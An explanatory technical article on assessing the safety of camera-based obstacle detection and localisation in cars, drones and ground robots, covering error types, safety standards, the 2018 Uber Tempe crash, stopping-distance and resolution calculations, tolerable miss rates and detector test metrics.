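# Safety assessment of camera-based navigation and obstacle detection in road vehicles, drones and ground robots

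## What a perception system does and how its errors cause collisions

Self-driving cars, drones and ground robots use cameras to work out where they are and what is in their way. Many also carry radar or lidar; lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Ground robots are unmanned land vehicles other than road cars and trucks, such as warehouse carriers, mining machines and pavement delivery robots. The perception system consists of the sensors and the software that turns their signals into a description of the surroundings and the vehicle's position. Safety assessment examines whether that description is accurate enough, and arrives early enough, for the vehicle to move among people at an acceptable risk.

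Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* that the planner, the software that chooses path and speed, has no second source against which to check the perception system's description of the surroundings. It therefore has to treat that description as true, and even a flawless planner can drive into a pedestrian who is missing from it.

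### From camera frame to brakes

Each camera frame is a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of every pixel. A detector searches the grid and draws rectangles around likely objects, giving each a confidence score. Today the detector is nearly always a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled example pictures. The software discards every rectangle that scores below a threshold set by the engineers. Lowering the threshold keeps more detections of real people, but also more false detections caused by shadows and reflections.

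Classification labels each rectangle as a pedestrian, cyclist, car or "other". A single image does not record distance, so the software must get it another way, such as from a second camera, the object's apparent size, radar or lidar.

A single frame cannot show movement, so a tracker links the rectangle in this frame to the rectangles in earlier frames and computes speed and direction. Between two frames the car moves 70 centimetres and the pedestrian only 7, so the tracker needs several frames to separate her walking from measurement noise. Prediction then extends the track forward. In two seconds she will be 2.8 metres further across, which may take her from the next lane into the car's path. The planner compares her predicted path with the car's, picks a speed and a steering angle, and signals the brakes. If all this takes half a second (again assumed), the car covers another 7 metres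 before it begins to slow.

### Finding obstacles and finding one's own position

A camera-based perception system uses the same images to detect obstacles and to estimate the vehicle's position. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong et al., 2020) describes a typical design with two cameras side by side. A scene interpretation component finds and labels obstacles and landmarks. A visual odometer follows small features from frame to frame and calculates from their shifts how the vehicle has moved and turned. Because the odometer measures only movement relative to a starting point, another component matches the landmarks to a map and corrects the position estimate.

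The jobs can fail separately. An overexposed image can make scene interpretation fail, while a group of objects all moving in the same direction can cause errors in the odometer. A vehicle with a wrong position estimate may detect every obstacle correctly and still leave its lane, or fly into a wall that its map places two metres to the left. The jobs also depend on each other. A car uses its position on the map to work out which lane a detected object occupies, and often uses the lane to predict where the object will go next.

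### Cars, drones and ground robots

Road vehicles move fast among people who have not been briefed about them. Lanes, signs and traffic rules make movements easier to predict, as long as everyone follows them. Up to Level 2 on the automation scale of the standards body SAE International, a person must supervise the driver-assistance system at all times. From Level 3 upwards, the driver may turn to other things, and the vehicle relies on its perception system alone to detect hazards. Stopping is usually possible, though not always safe.

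A drone has obstacles above and below as well as ahead, many of them thin, such as wires, branches and crane cables. Weight and battery limit the sensors it can carry. It cannot simply stop, because hovering in place requires a good estimate of position. Aviation rules also require the pilot, human or artificial, to see and avoid other aircraft, so a drone with nobody watching for them needs a detect-and-avoid function that notices them and keeps clear.

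Ground robots vary more than road vehicles or drones do. A warehouse carrier moves at walking pace over a flat floor, among trained workers, and can stop within a short distance. A driverless farm or mining vehicle may weigh many tonnes and has no lane markings to follow. Its hazards include ditches, drop-offs and people hidden by dust or crops. Tall grass is hard for a camera to assess because a harmless patch can look the same as one that hides a rock.

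### Kinds of error

A missed detection occurs when the system does not report a real obstacle, or reports it too late to act on. The vehicle then continues as if the way were clear. A false alarm occurs when the system reports an obstacle that is not there. The vehicle then brakes or swerves, and on a road it may be hit from behind because the following driver has no reason to expect a stop. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and many later design choices involve the same trade-off.

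With a wrong class, the system reports a real object under the wrong label. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display on which the moon appears as an amber traffic light, an error that could make a car slow down on an open road. Many systems also use labels to predict movement, so they predict that a pedestrian labelled as a car will move like a car. An object reported in the wrong place makes the vehicle brake too late, pass too close, or stop for something in the next lane. A broken track occurs when the software loses an object between frames or picks it up again as a new one. The software then loses the object's measured speed and direction and has to guess how it will move. Delay is how old the system's description of the scene is when the planner uses it. Every perception system has some delay, which becomes dangerous when it leaves the vehicle too little distance to stop.

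Not every perception error is hazardous. Molloy and McDermid discuss an image in which a detector misses three pedestrians at a crossing, one behind another person and two behind trees, but finds the person most exposed to traffic. They judge this result arguably safe. To separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, they adapt the hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts ask what prompts such as "no", "more" and "late" would mean at each point in a design. Based on experience with perception systems, they add the prompt "intermittent" for an object that is detected in some frames but not others, or whose label keeps changing.

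### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A dead camera, a corroded connector and a programming mistake are faults, meaning that something departs from its specification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers faults in road vehicles in ISO 26262. A camera system can also cause a crash when every part works as its makers intended. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers unreasonable risk from these "functional insufficiencies", which are limits in what the system can do, or in what its makers specified it to do, that cause harm although nothing is broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls these two sources technical limitations and incomplete requirements.

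An insufficiency can exist for years without causing harm until a triggering condition, such as low sun shining straight into the lens, turns it into a hazard. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the condition first causes a wrong output in one component, such as a detector missing an object, and this error then contributes to dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that the standard's formal definitions are circular, because they explain hazardous behaviour through insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and define both of those through hazardous behaviour.

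Engineers can guard against a fault with a spare part, but a second identical camera pointing into the same low sun will be blinded too. They can instead restrict the system's "operational design domain", the term standards use for the places, speeds, weather and light in which it is designed to work. A company that never runs its robots in fog does not have to show that they can cope with it, but it must show that they will not be out when fog forms.

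Learned detectors make insufficiencies harder to find. Boniol and colleagues explain that civil aviation developers break each software requirement down into smaller ones and then into code, and must show that every requirement leads to code and every line of code implements a requirement. This works for a program written to a plan, but a neural network's code is short and general, and its behaviour depends on tuned numbers, so no line describes what a pedestrian looks like. An engineer can still write a requirement such as "report every adult within 60 metres" but cannot trace it down to specific code. Boniol and colleagues add that the visual odometer also fits these rules poorly, even though it uses explicit geometry, because it discards bad measurements by a partly random procedure and aviation software is supposed to give the same output for the same input.

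So the assessor has to rely instead on how the detector performs on data that represent the operating conditions, on trials with real objects, and on how the vehicle behaves when the detector is wrong. Confidence scores are a poor substitute for this evidence because, as Molloy and McDermid note, networks are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training.

### The Tempe crash of 18 March 2018

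At 9:58 p.m. a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90 with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, was under software control with one operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The crash happened within the operating conditions Uber had set for its Tempe tests, which restricted driving to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed driving in the dark.

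The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
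| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
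| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; warning tone, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Radar detected the pedestrian at about 107 metres, so a test that counted only detections would have scored a success, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, and normally assumed that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if the label stayed the same, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid, who use the crash as their example of a late and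 intermittent error, write that the system identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB's record gives the label at that moment as "bicycle".

The lost history does not fully explain the wrong prediction. The recorded label stayed the same from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, yet the software still predicted a path along the left lane. The assumption that a bicycle follows its lane seems to have outweighed the measured movement, though the NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on more factors than its table lists. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer right around what it treated as a stationary object, but the pedestrian was walking to the right.

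Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to allow time for it to recheck the hazard or for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it feared false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, the software sounded a tone and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

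Some arithmetic shows how little room these rules left. To stop within both limits from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres, which the SUV passed roughly 2.2 seconds before impact, when the prediction still had her in the next lane. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away. Braking at once, but within both limits, would have cut the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the deceleration had to build up so slowly. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the figure is about 23 mph. (These estimates assume brakes that follow the command exactly.)

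The SUV also had Volvo's own automatic emergency brake, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement with its brake active. The SUV avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the brake's performance somewhat, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo rated the function for pedestrians.

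The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looking down at it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as one of the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only task was safety. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the video recordings of operators at work.

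The triggering condition, a person crossing between junctions, was familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had reported meeting such pedestrians, and their training included dummies that crossed this way. The software had no provision for such crossings. Under ISO 21448, published four years later, the missing goal would be a gap in the specification and the changing label a limit of performance. No sensor or system reported a failure during the trip. The fleet's record gave no warning either. The test vehicle was the striking vehicle in only two of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents under software control, and neither involved a pedestrian.

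When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and braked immediately even if it could only reduce the impact. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking also stayed active. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through its newer software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, though by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

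## How far and how reliably a vehicle must see

A useful requirement states what the software must determine about an obstacle, from what distance, and in how many encounters it may fail. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe would have met a requirement only to detect obstacles at 60 metres, because its radar picked her up from much further away. Engineers derive these requirements from the vehicle's hazards, its speed and brakes, and the level of risk that a regulator accepts.

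### Finding the errors that matter

Molloy and McDermid's guide-word method starts after a separate analysis has identified the dangers of the whole vehicle, such as hitting a person or leaving the lane. The analysts describe one scenario at a time: the road, the weather, the other people and vehicles, the event that starts it, and the outcomes that count as success or failure. For each piece of information the planner needs, such as the distance to the car ahead, they ask how it could differ from the truth. They use ten guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, reverse, early, late and intermittent. The older chemical-industry list also has "before" and "after", for steps in the wrong order. Molloy and McDermid omit both because the planner uses the finished description of the scene, regardless of the order in which the software found its parts.

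Molloy and McDermid illustrate "more" with a system for guiding taxiing aircraft that marked the joins in the concrete as well as the painted centre line. They illustrate "as well as" with a Tesla display that showed a crossing truck where there was only cloud. "Reverse" covers a change of sign, such as reporting that a pedestrian is walking away from the car when she is walking towards it. It also covers impossible values, such as a negative distance to the vehicle ahead, which a simple check can reject. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that killed two people at least partly because it did not respond to impossible values, so the check is worth writing down even if it seems obvious.

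For each deviation, the analysts record the hazard, its consequences, credible causes and a "derived safety requirement" that makes the cause rarer or the consequence milder. The rows below apply the method to a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h on a town street, with a pedestrian in its lane or about to enter it. The figures assume a half-second delay before the car brakes at 7 m/s².

| Prompt | Deviation | Consequence | Possible cause | Derived requirement |
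|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The system never reports her | Impact at 50 km/h | Dark clothes at night | Report adults in or near the lane from at least 21 m; set a tolerable miss rate |
| Late | The system reports her at 12 m | Impact at about 40 km/h | She steps out from behind a van | Drive more slowly past parked vehicles |
| More | The system places her 4 m too far away | Braking starts 4 m late; impact at about 27 km/h | Error in the distance estimate | Set a maximum distance error and add it to the detection range |
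| Intermittent | The system loses her for half a second, then treats her as new | Braking starts up to 7 m late | A passing cyclist hides her | Keep the track through short gaps |
| Other than | The system labels her as a post | The planner expects her to stay where she is | She is standing still, partly hidden | Allow for movement when the label is uncertain |
| As well as | The system reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow | Hard braking; the driver behind may hit the car | Low sun | Limit how often, and for how long, false alarms cause hard braking |

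A camera cannot see through a van, so the "late" row leads to a rule for the planner. The figures in the "no" and "as well as" rows both depend on the detector's threshold, so engineers have to set those figures together.

Molloy and McDermid consider the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway, and reply that the malfunctions they illustrate reached deployed systems. They accept that the number of combinations of functions, prompts and situations grows quickly, and that the same error can have different effects when a car is moving off and when it is holding its speed. Because they analyse each sensor separately, their method does not cover failures that affect several sensors at once. It also gives no estimate of how often an error may occur.

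*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) similarly ties the hazard rating to stopping distance, in this case for a driverless vehicle in a depot. It uses four prompts to identify eight hazards. It separates driving below 10 mph (16 km/h), where the vehicle stops within 10 metres and an impact is mild, from driving at 10 to 25 mph, where it needs more than 10 metres and an impact can kill. It also separates depots that restrict access from those where people can walk anywhere. The analysts work out an integrity level under ISO 26262 from the severity, the exposure and the chance of someone averting the harm. That level determines how rigorous the engineering must be and how rarely hardware may fail, but it does not specify how often a working detector may miss a person.

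### Stopping distance

An obstacle that the vehicle can avoid only by stopping has to be known to the planner before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes acting, and a the deceleration. The vehicle covers v·t before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while braking. The examples below assume a delay of 0.5 seconds.

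A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. At 110 km/h it needs about 82 metres, almost four times as far at little more than twice the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s² (also an assumed value), the distance at 110 km/h rises to about 132 metres. The formula slightly underestimates these distances because it assumes that the brakes reach full force at once.

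A drone at 15 m/s that slows at 5 m/s² needs 30 metres to stop. An off-road robot at 10 m/s that slows at 3 m/s² on loose ground needs about 22 metres. A warehouse carrier at 1.5 m/s needs less than 2 metres, even if it brakes at only 1 m/s².

A drone on a collision course with a light aircraft cannot rely on stopping, because the aircraft keeps coming. The drone needs time to notice the aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and move far enough away. If that takes 20 seconds and the closing speed is 70 m/s, the drone must detect the aircraft at 1,400 metres. The time and speed are assumptions, and aviation rules on detect-and-avoid determine how much separation the manoeuvre must leave.

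Solving the same formula for speed gives the highest safe speed for a known detection range. A car that reliably detects an obstacle at 50 metres can safely drive at up to about 83 km/h on the dry road and 65 km/h on the wet one. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, proposes setting speed limits this way for a simple lidar method whose limits can be analysed mathematically. The method always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar. If a safety standard required detection of everything at least 10 cm tall, this rule would give the distance from which the car can count on detection, and the car's braking ability would then determine the speed limit. *Perception Simplex* (2022) derives such speed limits for the case in which the main neural-network detector misses the obstacle altogether.

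### What a camera records at that distance

Take a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. If the pixels are spread evenly, there are 32 per degree, and one pixel covers about 0.55 mm for every metre of distance. (An ordinary lens gives about a tenth fewer pixels per degree in the middle of the picture, which does not alter the conclusions.)

| Vehicle and speed | Distance needed | Object | Pixels covered |
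|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 50 km/h | 21 m | Adult, 0.5 m wide | 44 |
| Car, 110 km/h | 82 m | Adult, 0.5 m wide | 11 |
| Car, 110 km/h | 82 m | Debris, 10 cm high | 2 |
| Drone, 15 m/s | 30 m | Wire, 1 cm thick | 0.6 |
| Drone and light aircraft, closing at 70 m/s | 1,400 m | Fuselage, 1.5 m wide | 2 |
| Off-road robot, 10 m/s | 22 m | Ditch, 0.5 m wide, from a height of 1 m | 2 |

For the car in town, darkness, a parked van or an unusual posture is more likely than low resolution to make it miss a pedestrian, since 44 pixels are plenty. The car takes about 2.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 metres in that time, so the requirement has to include people well to the side of its lane. At 110 km/h a standing truck is still large in the image, but low debris is not. A lens with a 30-degree view doubles the pixels on the debris but halves the width of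 the scene, so the car needs a second camera to cover the rest.

The wire is the hard case for the drone. At 30 metres, a 1 cm wire is little more than half a pixel wide, so it only tints the pixels along its length. Software may still pick out the faint line against an even sky because it is long and straight, but against trees it can disappear. Assuming a detector needs the wire to be three pixels wide, the drone detects it at about 6 metres and can stop in time only if it flies slower than 6 m/s. To get three pixels across the wire at 30 metres, the drone would need a lens with a field of view of about 12 degrees. The alternatives are a sensor that detects wires better, a map of known wires, or a route that keeps clear of them.

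At 1,400 metres, an approaching aircraft appears to the camera as a dot of about two pixels, because its wings, seen from the front, are thinner than a pixel. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed on a collision course, the dot stays in almost the same place in the image, so software that looks for movement has little to detect. The fuselage reaches 10 pixels only at about 275 metres, some four seconds before the collision. A drone needs six such cameras to cover the whole horizon. More pixels help, but clouds, haze and birds can hide or imitate a two-pixel dot however good the software is.

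The ditch is hard to see because of the viewing angle. A camera at height h looks over the near edge of a ditch of width w at distance R, and the angle between the near and far edges is approximately

angle = h·w / (R·(R + w))

A ditch half a metre wide, seen from a height of 1 metre at a distance of 20 metres, spans about 0.0012 radians, or 2 pixels. A rock half a metre high at the same distance spans 46 pixels. The ditch's angle shrinks with roughly the square of distance, so at 10 metres the ditch spans nearly 9 pixels.

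From distance R, a camera at height h sees only the top h·w/R of the far wall of a ditch of width w. Here that is 2.5 cm, so from 20 metres a ditch two metres deep looks much like a shallow rut. Twenty metres is also slightly less than the 22 metres the robot needs to stop. Raising the camera to 2 metres doubles the angle that the visible part of the wall covers. If the robot can recognise the ditch only at 10 metres, it has to drive at no more than about 6 m/s. Engineers who specify an off-road robot therefore need a separate detection distance for gaps in the ground, because a range measured on rocks or people is a poor guide to the range for ditches.

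### Distance errors and missing frames

A system can locate an obstacle correctly in the image and still misjudge its distance. Bansal and colleagues point out that underestimating the distance makes the vehicle drive less efficiently but does not make it hit the obstacle, while overestimating it delays every decision based on that distance. They therefore ask for a strict upper limit on overestimates, which the planner can subtract from every reading.

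For a pair of cameras, that limit depends strongly on distance. The pair estimates distance from disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images. In *Urban Area Unmanned Aerial Systems Sensor Capabilities for Ensuring Ground Hazards Safety*, Bouyssounouse and Ippolito derive the error in this estimate for drones that must avoid people on the ground. When the disparity error Δd is small, the distance error is about z²·Δd/(b·f), where z is the distance, b the spacing of the cameras and f their focal length in pixels.

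In their model the disparity error can reach one pixel either way, though smaller errors are more likely. With two of the cameras described above, mounted 20 cm apart, an obstacle measured at 82 metres may be only 66 metres away. A car at 110 km/h that waits for the 82-metre reading before reacting would hit a stationary obstacle at about 54 km/h. At a reading of 21 metres, the same disparity error shifts the distance by little more than a metre. Mounting the cameras further apart, using a longer lens or averaging over frames reduces the distance error. Using lidar also reduces it, because lidar's error grows only in proportion to distance, according to Bansal and colleagues.

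The car also travels some distance while its tracker collects the several frames it needs to confirm an obstacle. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates the number of distance estimates available between first detection and the last moment to brake as k = r·f/v, rounded down, where r is the spare distance beyond the braking distance, f is the number of estimates per second and v is the speed. Suppose a car detects obstacles at 100 metres and makes ten estimates a second. At 50 km/h it has 79 spare metres, enough for 56 estimates. At 110 km/h it has 18 spare metres, enough for five. If its tracker needs five frames, the system still works at 110 km/h but has no frames to spare.

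A vehicle must also keep detecting an obstacle after first seeing it. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a vehicle ahead on the motorway vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. The controller treated it as new and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the distance to the vehicle ahead fell below one metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, against 2.3 per cent with correct perception. The result depends on how this controller handles reappearing objects, and one that kept the old track might brake earlier. *The missing link* (2021) defines a "hazardous misperception" as a sequence of wrong frames that causes dangerous behaviour in a given scenario. Under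 that definition, the requirement in the motorway case applies to the longest detection gap the vehicle can tolerate, rather than to single frames.

### Tolerable miss rates

Even a system with enough range will sometimes miss an obstacle. Engineers can work back from an acceptable collision rate to the acceptable chance of a miss:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a miss × chance that a miss ends in a collision

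An encounter is a situation in which the vehicle will hit a particular obstacle unless it reacts. A miss here counts over the whole approach, not over a single frame. Suppose that a car has one such encounter every ten hours, that one miss in ten ends in a collision because the pedestrian jumps back or another safeguard steps in, and that the target is 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, or one in ten million hours. Then

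0.1 × p × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷, so p = 10⁻⁵

The system may miss at most one obstacle in 100,000 encounters (p = 10⁻⁵). All three inputs are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to each. A car in a busy city centre might have ten encounters an hour, which lowers p to 10⁻⁷. If a miss ends in a collision 27 per cent of the time, as in the simulated motorway runs, p falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Those runs all placed a vehicle ahead in a situation that called for emergency braking, so they do not give a rate for ordinary driving, but they do show that an engineer needs evidence before assuming that only one miss in ten ends in a collision.

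A high detection rate on single frames does not by itself show that a detector can reach p = 10⁻⁵, because misses in successive frames are correlated. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) gives the collision probability in a critical approach as (1 − P_d)^m, where P_d is the chance of detection in one frame and m is the number of frames before it is too late to avoid a collision. For a detector that finds the obstacle in 90 per cent of frames, with five frames available, the formula gives one miss in 100,000 approaches. But this treats the frames as independent, and a pedestrian whose coat blends into the background in one frame usually blends into it in the next. If low sun blinds the camera for the whole of one approach in a thousand (an assumption), the miss rate cannot be lower than about 10⁻³, a hundred times the tolerable value, however many frames there are. The requirement therefore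 has to apply to whole encounters, and has to be met separately in difficult conditions.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, do the calculation for motorways using traffic data. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures, where a failure here is a collision.) From HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic, they estimate that missing a vehicle ahead would be dangerous about 20 per cent of the time. For a target of one severe collision in 10⁷ hours, they allow 5 × 10⁻⁷ severe misses per hour. This is close to the worked case above, which has the same target and allows 10⁻⁶ misses per hour of driving (0.1 encounters × 10⁻⁵). The 10⁻⁵ is a chance per encounter, which is easy to confuse with the errors per hour that Oboril and colleagues use.

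Oboril and colleagues then applied their model to a lidar detector from academic research, tested on 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total, and the model predicted one severe collision about every 0.4 hours. They present this as an illustration, since they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still, and they expect a production system with several sensors to do much better. They also treated each of the 17 frames as a separate error, and counting the three misses instead would give one collision every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that an error rate per frame cannot distinguish one long miss from many short ones, and that the speeds in the HighD recordings do not fully represent German motorway driving. Their traffic data also come from human drivers, and an automated car may get into dangerous situations more or less often.

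They leave false alarms out of the calculation because, in their motorway data, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and triggered continuous hard braking. They find that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h leads to a severe collision only if the driver behind is following within 20 metres. So, at least on motorways, a requirement for false alarms can focus on how long they last. Bansal and colleagues had investigation reports for four fatal crashes. In all four, the system had missed or disregarded an obstacle, though Bansal and colleagues caution that this was not necessarily the cause.

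### Where the targets come from

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, each manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria. The figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour also appears in a footnote to the regulation as adopted, but as an indicative value and in a different unit, fatalities per hour of operation. It is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

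The worked case used collisions, which are far more frequent than deaths. If one collision in ten killed someone (also an assumption), 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour would permit 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour and a miss rate of 10⁻⁴. But missed pedestrians can account for only part of that allowance, since planning errors, hardware faults and other causes also kill people. If their share is a tenth, the tolerable miss rate is again 10⁻⁵.

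Oboril and colleagues based a safety goal for automated vehicles on human driving. They divided the 252.8 billion kilometres driven on German motorways in 2019 by 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries and assumed an average speed of 100 km/h, which gives one such accident in about 130,000 hours. They set the goal for automated vehicles 10 to 100 times higher, at 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours per accident.

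Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, a guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn against relying too heavily on the footnote. Its value describes a whole transport system, not a particular vehicle, route or set of operating conditions. A driverless shuttle should be compared with human-driven buses, and a robotaxi with taxis. Accident records also differ in their definitions and leave out many minor crashes. Drivers in fatal crashes, whether or not at fault, are not typical of competent and careful drivers, so an average that includes them may be too lenient a standard. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could compensate for such gaps with a stricter target. They also warn that simply adding up the remaining risks of rare situations can mislead, and recommend combining the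 numbers with qualitative arguments. Multiplying separate chances, as the formula above does, is sound only if the system's design gives reason to believe the failures are statistically independent.

Global rules adopted by a United Nations forum in June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A January draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, adds the word "careful". An official in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. To derive a miss rate, a manufacturer must first turn "competent and careful" into a collision rate, but accident statistics do not single out such drivers, as Ciuffo and colleagues point out.

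For drones, the calculation must also include the chance that a person is underneath. A drone that hits a wire over an empty field destroys itself but hurts nobody. Bouyssounouse and Ippolito multiply the likelihood of each possible accident by its cost, add up the results, and require the total to stay below a threshold δ. In their invented example, a collision with a person has an expected cost of $2,330, including $2,000 from the 0.2 per cent chance of a major injury. They include some risk to people even when the cameras detect nobody below, because no sensor detects everyone. They don't set a value for δ, and they leave it to the US Federal Aviation Administration to decide what cost to assign to an injury or a death.

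## What test scores on recorded images show

Developers usually test a detector on recorded images before they put it in a vehicle. People draw and label a box around every pedestrian, car or sign in each image, and software compares the detector's boxes with theirs. One run can cover thousands of objects, and developers can repeat it after every change. The resulting score is harder to relate to a requirement such as one miss in 100,000 encounters.

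### Recall, precision and average precision

A detected box rarely matches the labelled box exactly, so tests usually decide whether the two count as the same object by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detected box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5 and others 0.7, so the same box can be a hit in one test and a miss in another.

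Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Take a set of images with five labelled pedestrians, in which the detector draws six boxes:

| Confidence | Real pedestrian? | Recall down to this box | Precision down to this box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.00 |
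| 0.80 | No | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.8 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds four of the five pedestrians and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.85, it finds two and raises none. Average precision (AP) combines all thresholds in one number. Each time recall rises, the tester multiplies the rise by the precision at that point, and then adds up the products:

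AP = 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.71

Some benchmarks smooth the precision figures before calculating AP, which gives 0.72 here. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over object types. If the detector scores 0.95 on cars, 0.71 on pedestrians and 0.50 on cyclists, its mAP is 0.72, which does not show how poorly it finds cyclists. A vehicle drives with one confidence threshold, and AP does not show how many people the detector misses at that threshold.

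Box overlap works poorly for the thin obstacles that matter to drones. If a vertical wire is two pixels wide and the detector places it one pixel to the side, the IoU is only a third and the detection counts as a miss, although it would have given the drone enough warning.

### A stop sign from requirement to test result

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, follows one detector from the vehicle's safety requirements to a test result. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, a document on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The detector has to find traffic signs on British roads in video camera images.

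The analysis starts from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs it will pass, the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs, and the braking distance in bad conditions. In the example, the detector must therefore find a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of frames where there is none, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

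If the system processes ten frames a second, the second requirement allows one false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The decision software can filter out most of these by waiting for several detections in a row, but that does not help with an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

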